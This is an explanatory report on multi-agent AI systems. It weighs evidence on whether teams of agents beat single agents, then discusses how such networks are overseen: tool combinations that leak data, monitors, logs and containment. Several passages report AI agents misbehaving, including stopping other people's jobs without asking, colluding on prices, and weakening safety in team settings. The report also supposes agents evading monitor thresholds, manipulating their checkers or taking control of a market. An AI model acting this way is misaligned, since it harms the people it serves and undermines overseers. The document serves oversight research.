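But the amount a customer saves will shrink. Suppose a job costs $10 with a general model and $1 with a specialist. If both prices fall by a factor of ten, the saving drops from $9 to 90 cents. The customer still has to find the specialist, check that it is reliable and deal with its mistakes, and that work may not shrink as fast. Specialists should therefore survive mainly where the volume of work is very large or where they have data that nobody else has.

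MCP's rapid growth supports the claim that protocols have made connections easier. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly add that adoption could still be slow, as it was with electricity, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. Connected agents may also still work poorly together. Each agent has its own record of the work so far and must compress it into messages for the others, so some information is lost even with a better message format.

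### Teams against one agent with the same budget

The largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and design. One design was a single agent and the other four were teams:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
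- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk among themselves.

Every design had the same tools, instructions and total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. This is the right baseline for the patchwork hypothesis, since a team that gets three times the computing should do better anyway. These are the average success rates:

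| Task set | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The first row is close to a test of the example from Tomašev and colleagues and is the best evidence for their view. A single agent with all the tools did much worse than a centralised team, in which one agent studied news and regulation, another the company filings and a third the effects on operations. The single agent worked through the same sources one after another and did not study any of them in enough depth.

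The last row shows the opposite. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages, even though the task had only three steps. Across all the tasks and designs, using a team had an average effect of almost zero (−0.3%).

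Kim and colleagues chose the structure of the centralised teams, but the orchestrator, itself a language model, divided each task, so nobody had to plan in advance how to split up a particular company's accounts. The Minecraft result shows that letting the orchestrator divide tasks can also do harm, since it divided work that it should have left whole.

The financial result does not show that complementary specialists are useful, because the members of each team had the same tools and normally ran on the same broad model. The teams did better because several copies could read different documents at once. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams of mixed models on the web research tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. The experiment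 was small and none of the models was a true specialist, but it showed no sign of the benefit from variety that the hypothesis needs.

### Is there a 45% ceiling?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, teams will become less useful as single agents improve, and any period in which a patchwork outperforms a single agent may be short.

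The evidence for this ceiling is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because, they say, it survives two strict statistical checks. But it is the single agent's score that passes both checks, which shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent tend to be easier for teams too. The ceiling depends on the interaction between that score and the number of agents, which they describe as only suggestive after one check and as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect after the other.

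The table also shows an exception to the 45% rule. Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent at office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. But the rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases in the two task sets added later, on software and the command line. Each of those cases used only 20 tasks, so individual scores could be off by 20 points.

Whether a team helps seems to depend more on whether the work divides into parts that agents can do at the same time than on how badly a single agent does. A single agent did about equally badly at financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, but teams helped a lot only with financial analysis.

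Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict how well a system will perform, and it picked the best design for 87% of the combinations they held out for testing. However, a simple version based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in scores, and adding all the measures of coordination raised this only to 37.3%. The quality of the model and the nature of the task mattered more than the details of how the agents worked together.

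Larger teams also spend much more effort on coordination. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. By extrapolation, a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent about seven. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow as agents become more numerous and interact more densely, given enough computing. On these figures, the computing would have to grow much faster than the team.

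### Do teams multiply errors by 17?

In the study, independent teams failed on 63% of the tasks, 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed on 53%. The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that teams failed on that many times more tasks, because even a team that failed on every task would fail less than twice as often as the single agent.

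The larger numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' work. This is strange to measure in an independent team, whose members never exchange messages. The measure also had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability p, and a single wrong part spoils the result. The job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. With three agents and a 10% error rate, it fails 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one part does. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the job fails only about 7% of the time.

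*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and notes that the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is consistent with a checkpoint stopping errors from spreading. The difference is in the expected direction, but the bound also means that a team of four can multiply failures by at most four, so 17.2 cannot be a multiple of the failure rate.

The checks did catch some kinds of error. Single agents failed to use information they already had in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication, introduced a new problem in 12% of cases, when their agents misread messages, clashed over who should do what or had different versions of the facts.

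### Why teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of work by seven popular multi-agent systems. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

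The developers of these systems mostly chose the agents' roles in advance, often by imitating a human company. Cemri and colleagues improved the results by redesigning the system around the agents. This supports the view that organisation matters, but much of the organisation still came from people.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of failures in teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, an agent in the minority was right but gave way when the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in a fixed sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both faults arise from how the agents interact, so a test of each agent alone could easily miss them.

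Lists of failures in multi-agent systems cannot show that teamwork caused them, because a single agent might have failed on the same tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a related limitation. It traces how mistakes spread through discussions between agents, but only when the discussion ended with a wrong answer. Some of the same mistakes may be just as common in discussions that reached a correct answer.

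### Coordination that exists only in the group

A team can outscore its members simply because several attempts are better than one. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a stricter criterion, under which a group's behaviour is emergent only if its members together carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. They call such information "synergy".

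A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together settle it. In the notation of information theory, where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y:

I(switch 1; light) = 0

I(switch 2; light) = 0

I(both switches; light) = 1

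The whole bit is synergy. By contrast, two thermometers in the same room carry redundant information, because the second mostly repeats the first.

The staircase light shows synergy even though it is not intelligent and an electrician designed it to work this way. Synergy can therefore show that the parts depend on each other, but not that an ability arose without anyone designing it.

Riedl applied the idea to groups of ten agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target. To succeed, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

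Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three versions of the game. The first had only the rules. The second gave each agent a personality and a life history. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of his tests used this score:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's contribution. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' contributions do, even when the predictive power of each contribution is added up.

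The typical score was above zero in all three versions, after corrections for chance patterns in short records. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from pooling the groups and doesn't show which ones were coordinated.

Telling agents to think about others had a clearer effect. They settled into lasting roles, with some regularly guessing lower than others, and the group's behaviour became much more predictable, but these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the rest. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. This makes sense, because the agents need different roles and have to respond to the same goal.

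The rules of the game divided the task by giving each agent control of one part of the sum, and Riedl supplied the personalities and the instruction. But nobody assigned any agent the role of guessing low, so these roles are a modest example of emergence in the ordinary sense. They also depended on capable agents. Groups that ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging past the target.

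One agent that controlled the whole sum could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. Using ten agents creates the difficulty that their coordination then solves, and in the early trials each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The game was not meant to show that teams beat individuals, and Riedl does not claim that it does.

### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab, divides work to an extreme degree. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out all the moves themselves had failed beyond five or six disks.

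MAKER uses new agents for every move. Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.

Suppose an agent gets a move right with probability p, and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If the winner must lead by k votes, the system gets the move right with probability

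1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, the effect on the whole puzzle is dramatic:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The real system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and made every move correctly. The calculation assumes that errors are random, and most of them were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 positions, it never got the same one wrong both times. A few positions were harder for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

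This voting is practical because the steps are small. At the same error rate, an agent that had to produce 10,000 moves at a time would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so the system would need a very large number of attempts before the correct answer was three votes ahead. The expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of moves each agent has to make.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the system solved a problem one agent could not. That is true of an agent that has to list every move without tools. But their experiments left out models with tools, and they acknowledge that a computer program can solve the puzzle, so a single agent that can write and run code could solve it too.

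People also did nearly all the thinking about how to do the task. Meyerson and colleagues made each step a single move and put the complete strategy into every prompt. A fixed loop passed the position from agent to agent. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. By the definitions used here, MAKER is a fixed pipeline with a very good method of correcting errors.

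All the agents answer the same question, so the voting works through redundancy rather than complementary skills. It shows that a network can be far more reliable than its members, but not that it can handle a wider range of tasks, which the patchwork hypothesis requires.

A later version of MAKER is meant to automate the planning. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the answers, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying long numbers. Multiplication is an easy case, since schoolchildren learn a standard way to break it up. The researchers acknowledge that the approach depends on whether important problems can be split up this way and whether a system can find out how at a reasonable cost.

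### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

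This is an impressive result for a collective, but the collective was not a patchwork of narrow tools, because its agents ran on a general model that could already do advanced mathematics. Genewein and colleagues discuss large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. On that route, the members are already general when they join, whereas in the patchwork hypothesis generality emerges only after narrow tools are connected.

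The number of agents may have mattered mostly for speed. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century at the same pace. That speed is a real advantage even if one agent could eventually have found the proof. To show that the group could do something its members could not, researchers would have to give one agent the same total computation and enough time, and see whether it still failed.

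Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so a team can try thousands of approaches and reject faulty proofs, however convincing they look. The agents in the forecasting teams had no comparable way to check which of their teammates was right.

It is less clear who supplied the strategy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the plan, and the agents' achievement was carrying it out.

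### What would count as evidence from an open network?

Kim, Riedl and Meyerson each studied a closed system in which researchers chose the members, the task and the rules of communication. But Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that nobody planned. The natural place to look for one is an open network such as Moltbook, a social network where people's AI agents post and reply to each other.

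Agents' posts alone would be poor evidence, because an agent may announce a plan on its owner's instructions, and a lively discussion may not lead to any work. A useful study would record which agents delegate tasks to which others, whether the results are correct, and how much of the plan came from the owners. It would also give the same tasks to the best single agent in the network, with the same tools and budget. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large groups will develop specialised roles or hierarchies on their own, or whether communication overhead will prevent it.

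### Which claims do the results support?

Even coverage, the weakest of the four claims, is not guaranteed. Every Minecraft team included agents running on a model that could do many of the tasks alone, but all four kinds of team did much worse than a single agent. This was partly because the members had to share a fixed budget, which a real network might not. But a network can still lose abilities that its members have if it divides up a task it should have passed to one member.

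The composition claim is well supported. MAKER completed a sequence of moves that no single call to its model could have produced, and the financial teams did much better than one agent with the same tools. Both systems were made up of language models, which have broad abilities even when a developer gives them a narrow task.

The orchestrators in the financial teams give the generality claim some support, because they divided up tasks without a person planning each division. But the models they ran on were already general. None of these experiments showed that really narrow members could handle new kinds of tasks together. The patchwork hypothesis predicts that a network can be general when its best member is not, and none of the experiments found such a network. The hypothesis could still be right about a network that nobody has tested, but that network would have to outperform single models,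 which keep improving.

The experiments provide no evidence for the agency claim. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could have aims distinct from those of its members, as philosophers argue companies can. Riedl's groups came closest to behaving as a unit, but their goal of hitting the target came from the rules every agent received. To pass the test described earlier, a group would have to keep pursuing an aim that came from neither its instructions nor any of its members.

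## Overseeing networks of tools and agents

A network of tools and agents can do harm without being generally intelligent or having a goal of its own, even if it consists of only two ordinary tools.

Suppose an office assistant runs on a language model with two tools, one that reads the files on an employee's computer and one that sends email. Separate reviewers test the tools and approve both, the file reader because it cannot send anything and the email tool because it has no access to files. Once a developer connects both to the same model, the assistant can email salary records outside the company, which neither tool could do alone. This could happen without bad intentions if an employee asks the assistant to send a client everything in the project folder, forgetting that the folder also holds a spreadsheet of staff pay.

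Both reviewers were right about their own tool, but whether private data can leak depends on the whole path from the file to the outside world, and each reviewer saw only half of it. The composition claim, that connected components can do what none can do alone, applies to harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a similar example in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They advise companies never to give one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. Untrusted web content is a risk because a model may mistake text on a page for instructions from its user.

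Nobody can approve every combination of tools in advance. Ten tools can be combined in 1,013 ways, including 45 pairs, and the public tools that Stein counted form almost 16 billion pairs. It is more practical to find out where private data and unvetted text enter the system, which tools can send or change something outside it, and whether a path connects them. The company can then put a check on that path. For example, software could mark all text from private folders and ask the employee before any of it goes into an email. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that enforces such rules in a separate program, so the rules hold even when malicious text has misled the model. This kind of check needs a point that all the data passes through. One company's assistant can have such a point, but agents from different companies usually don't share one.

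### Coordinator, combination or network

An overseer has to watch different things depending on where the risk lies:

| Source of risk | Example | What to watch | Who can watch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The model emails a whole folder when one file would do | Its choices with its real tools and instructions, checked again when the model changes | The assistant's developer |
| Combination of tools | One agent can both read private files and send mail | Paths from private data or untrusted text to outside actions | Whoever grants the permissions |
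| Network | Hundreds of purchasing agents react to a shortage in the same way | Total orders, prices, and how alike the agents' choices are | A marketplace or regulator with data from many firms |

Changing one part of the system at a time helps to find the source of a problem. If the problem disappears when the developer switches to a different model, the coordinator is the likely cause. If it disappears when the developer removes a tool, the likely cause is the combination of tools. If every agent behaves well alone and the problem starts only when many run together, the overseer has to study the network.

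The last column matters as much as the others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, classify networks by how far the agents are under a common authority. One organisation may govern all the agents and be able to change any of them. Several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules, but none can correct the others' agents by itself. On the open internet there may be no common authority. At each stage, an organisation is less able to apply the controls it needs.

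Reid and colleagues also consulted a selection of companies about their practice in mid-2026. They had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across different parts of its business through explicit protocols. But employees' separate assistants could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company can have a network of agents without deciding to build one.

### One agent and nine agents on the same job

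The most direct remedy is to test the whole system, which developers rarely did in 2026. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety reports developers publish with new models contained almost no tests of several agents together. He argues that a group of agents is often unsafe even when each member is safe, and that monitoring each agent separately can miss a harmful task split among several.

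In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test of one agent can mislead. They gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The team's project manager split each job into eight parts, one for each programmer.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, including 28 with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

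No program could both catch 27 of the 28 patients and stay within the $1,000 budget. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms, and a budget of $1,000 would pay to treat only 14 people. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money. In a second job, they wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles, but the popular articles were mostly misinformation.

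The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
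| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the team's model alone, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis job, the teams tended to do less of this than the single agent. Each programmer kept to its own part, much as bystanders at an accident may each assume that someone else will call an ambulance. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours.

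This explanation is plausible for sepsis but less so for news, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The researchers also told the model reading the records how each run had ended. This may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat helped some teams but not others. Review by other agents was no better, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. The most effective change made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit anyone's work, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the job. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as a single agent. The news teams came within a few points of a single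 agent, except those using Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

The safety score is flawed because a program that treated every patient would get full marks, and all the models came from one company. But neither limitation explains why the same model accepted more missed cases when it worked in a team. An overseer can act on this finding with fairly little effort by checking that some agent or person has the job of testing the assembled system and the authority to change it.

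### Agents that serve different people

Those nine agents all worked for one client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same limited resource. Across five models and 77 scenarios, it compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic whose calendar was full, so each booking meant moving another patient. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, with Claude Sonnet 5 in brackets. The clinic figures are for scenarios in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

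| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
| Software release | Share of best possible value | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 85% (60%) | 70% (45%) |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered a meal or booked a trip together, and one person had a particular request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

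The causes differed between settings. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An overseer who watched only the total value would therefore reward this interference, even though the owners of the stopped jobs would resent it.

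The group orders failed because of how messages were delivered. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but the message had reached the text its model was reading in only 47% to 67%. The other messages arrived too late. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a simple rule that stopped the ordering software from completing an order while the agent had unread messages. With Opus 5, the request was honoured in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

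Better instructions fixed most of the clinic's problems. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 teams improved from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, although the comparison is uneven because only the teams received the new instructions. The researchers could write these instructions only after studying how the teams had failed.

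A single agent for everyone is also not always possible. Competing companies will not give their plans to a shared agent, and people who meet through a public booking page have no common employer to appoint one.

### When agents are too alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a different kind of failure, which comes from running many copies of one model. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. Matching names are harmless, but copies that act alike can also overload a shared system. Agents that managed jobs in a queue with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

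In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to message each other, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. An overseer who monitored only messages would have missed this, because the evidence was in the prices.

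Testing whole systems is the best way to find problems like these, but it takes a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with a single model and one kind of team, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Each test also covers only the team tested. The members of an open network change from day to day, so developers can test samples of likely teams but not the network itself.

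### What a tool registry can reveal

Regulators can also watch which tools developers publish. Stein counted public tools for agents as part of a project with the Bank of England. Such a count can detect changes early, including the rapid growth in payment tools. For example, an independent developer published a tool connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built the same connection into its own products and eight months before OpenAI did.

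However, a registry shows too little about the risks in this section. It lists a file reader and a mail tool separately, without showing which agents have both. It also leaves out tools that companies build for their own use. General-purpose tools are a growing problem for this method, because a download of a browser tool doesn't show whether an agent will use it to read the news or to move money. Stein suggests tracking the published instructions that tell agents how to use general tools for particular jobs. He also warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

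A registry is therefore a good way to decide where to look. If payment tools multiply, a financial regulator has a reason to ask banks for records of what agents actually do.

### Identifiers and logs

To follow up a problem, an overseer needs to find out which agents took part and who is responsible for them. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, should have a permanent, unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Without such identifiers, a banned agent could return under a new name, or one owner could pose as many different owners. Reid and colleagues count identity and logging among the foundations for other controls, and point out that deterrents such as dismissal do not work on an agent that exists only for the length of a task.

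The proposed log is one that people can add to but not secretly change. The usual method is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes at all. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. An inspector who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. But the inspector cannot tell from the hashes whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or whether the agents did anything outside the recorded channels.

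The group orders show how much it matters what a log records. An investigator who had only a log of messages sent would see that the ordering agent had been told about the request, and might conclude that the agent ignored it. Only a log of the model's input at the time it placed the order would show that the message arrived too late. Such a log contains a lot of private information, which makes companies less willing to share it. A narrower log of public commitments, of the kind Singh wanted in the 1990s, would be easier to share, but investigators could explain less with it.

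### From one blackboard to many records

A blackboard system such as Hearsay-II was easier to inspect. It kept its competing guesses in one place, and one scheduler chose each step, so its designers could trace a spoken question from sound to answer. The record didn't show the components' internal reasoning, but it covered everything the components passed to each other.

MCP and A2A guarantee neither a common record nor a common scheduler. If a traveller's agent asks an airline's agent to rebook a flight, each side can keep a record of the messages. But the traveller's side has no record of the tools the airline's agent used, and nobody has a full record of both agents' actions. If the airline's agent passes part of the job to a hotel's agent, some of the records will be in a third party's files.

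Checking for faults in advance is also harder. Engineers could find endless loops in OPUS, the Hubble telescope's data pipeline, before they ran it, because short files listed each program's triggers. A language model has no such list, and whether agent A will pass a job to agent B, and B back to A, depends on what they read at the time.

A company can still give its own agents one shared log and one coordinator. A blackboard system included both, but companies that connect their agents through open protocols have to agree to add them and pay for them.

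### DeepMind's four layers

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these measures into one plan for a market in which agents buy and sell services. They expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes, so they propose four layers.

- The rules of the market form the first layer. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee, because it makes searching slower for everyone else. Before a risky job, an agent would deposit money that it loses if it acts maliciously or carelessly. If transactions suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow trading or stop it.
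- Each agent would also have to meet minimum standards. It must resist malicious text, work inside its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised person orders it to. Stopping an agent has to include stopping any work it has passed to others.
- Overseers would monitor the market as it runs, with the power to intervene. They would keep some alarm thresholds secret, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.
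- Outside the market, governments and insurers would set standards, assign liability, charge riskier agents more, and prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power.

The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of harmful events. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.1⁴, or one event in 10,000, gets past all four, but if every layer misses the same events, one in ten does. Anthropic's experiments suggest that such overlap is a real danger when the traders and the automated monitors run on the same model. Anderson recommends always running monitors on a different model from the traders, ideally one from a different family.

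The most demanding proposal is to insulate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check their outputs before they affected the real world. An agent could compare flights, for example, but could not buy a seat until someone approved it. If agents proposed 10,000 purchases a day and each took a minute to check, the market would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and at that pace they would probably approve nearly everything.

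Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the market is valuable because its agents can affect the real world, and that every opening that allows this can also let harm out. They prefer a market with a limited number of monitored openings to a sealed one, but acknowledge that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

It is also unclear why firms would join the market, since agents outside it would avoid its fees and delays. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. Banks and hospitals may do so, but someone who wants a cheap flight is less likely to. The most popular tools are moving the other way, increasingly letting agents act on the open web. Whoever ran the central directory and the circuit breakers would also have great power over the market, so a company, a government or the agents themselves might try to take control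 of it.

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of these measures are not yet fully developed, and present the plan as a call for research. But a company can adopt some parts this year, such as limiting each agent's permissions, keeping a protected log and installing a circuit breaker, without waiting for an insulated market.

### Are limited specialists safer?

Hyland and colleagues argue that a network of deliberately limited agents can be safer than one broad model. A broad model that is good at planning and persuasion may use those abilities for purposes nobody wanted, and the abilities are hard to remove without making the model worse at everything else. A limited agent would have access only to the data and tools it needs for its own job. Inspectors could check it against a short description of what it may receive and produce, and they could read the messages between agents more easily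 than the internal workings of a large model. Drexler made a similar case for AI services in 2019.

In the office assistant example, the company could replace the single agent with two, one that reads files and another that sends mail. If the two can exchange any text they like, the split doesn't help, because the file agent can pass the salary records to the mail agent, which can send them out. If the file agent may pass on only a date or a yes or no, the mail agent can still tell a client whether the report is finished, but the spreadsheet cannot leave by this route. The protection comes more from the narrow connection than from the number of agents. The same restriction stops the assistant from emailing a file that the employee does want to send.

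Hyland and colleagues accept that limits reduce ability somewhat, that some work can't be divided neatly, and that a coordinator with access to everything would in effect be a broad model. They suggest giving coordinators narrow powers, using several that check each other, and passing critical decisions to people. This would reduce the danger, but the evidence on coordination suggests that it would also reduce performance. Dividing a new problem requires understanding it, and in most successful systems so far, a broad model or a person has done this.

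Srinivasan and colleagues' results raise a difficulty for this proposal. Their programming agents had narrow assignments, and the finished program was unsafe partly because the agents kept to them. The most effective remedy relied on an agent with authority over everyone's work, the kind of agent a system of limited specialists is meant to avoid. The test is not decisive, because the team consisted of broad models with small jobs, whereas Hyland and colleagues would also limit what each agent is able to do. But it shows that narrow responsibilities can leave gaps that somebody has to fill.

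They also suggest that regulators could assess the parts of such a system individually, as they do in aviation and medicine. Assessing the file reader and the mail tool this way would repeat the original mistake unless the assessment also covered the connection between them. With that addition, limited specialists are a sensible choice for routine work whose steps people already understand, such as processing claims, but a less convincing replacement for broad models in open-ended work.

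### Who answers for a combined system?

If the assistant sends the salary records to a client, the employee, the employer, the developer who connected the tools, the makers of the tools and the company that trained the model could blame each other. The European Union's AI Act settles part of this. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a guide updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU amended the law in 2026. Parts of it already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028.

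The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, modifies it substantially, or puts it to a high-risk use. An employer that turned a general assistant into a system for screening job applicants could therefore take on those duties. This rule is sensible for combined systems because it makes the organisation that created the new use responsible for it. But most obligations for high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027.

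The rule is harder to apply when nobody put the network together. If a traveller's agent finds an airline's agent through a public protocol and the two produce a harmful result, neither company has necessarily modified or repurposed the other's product. The network is certainly not one model, and it is unclear whether it counts as one system.

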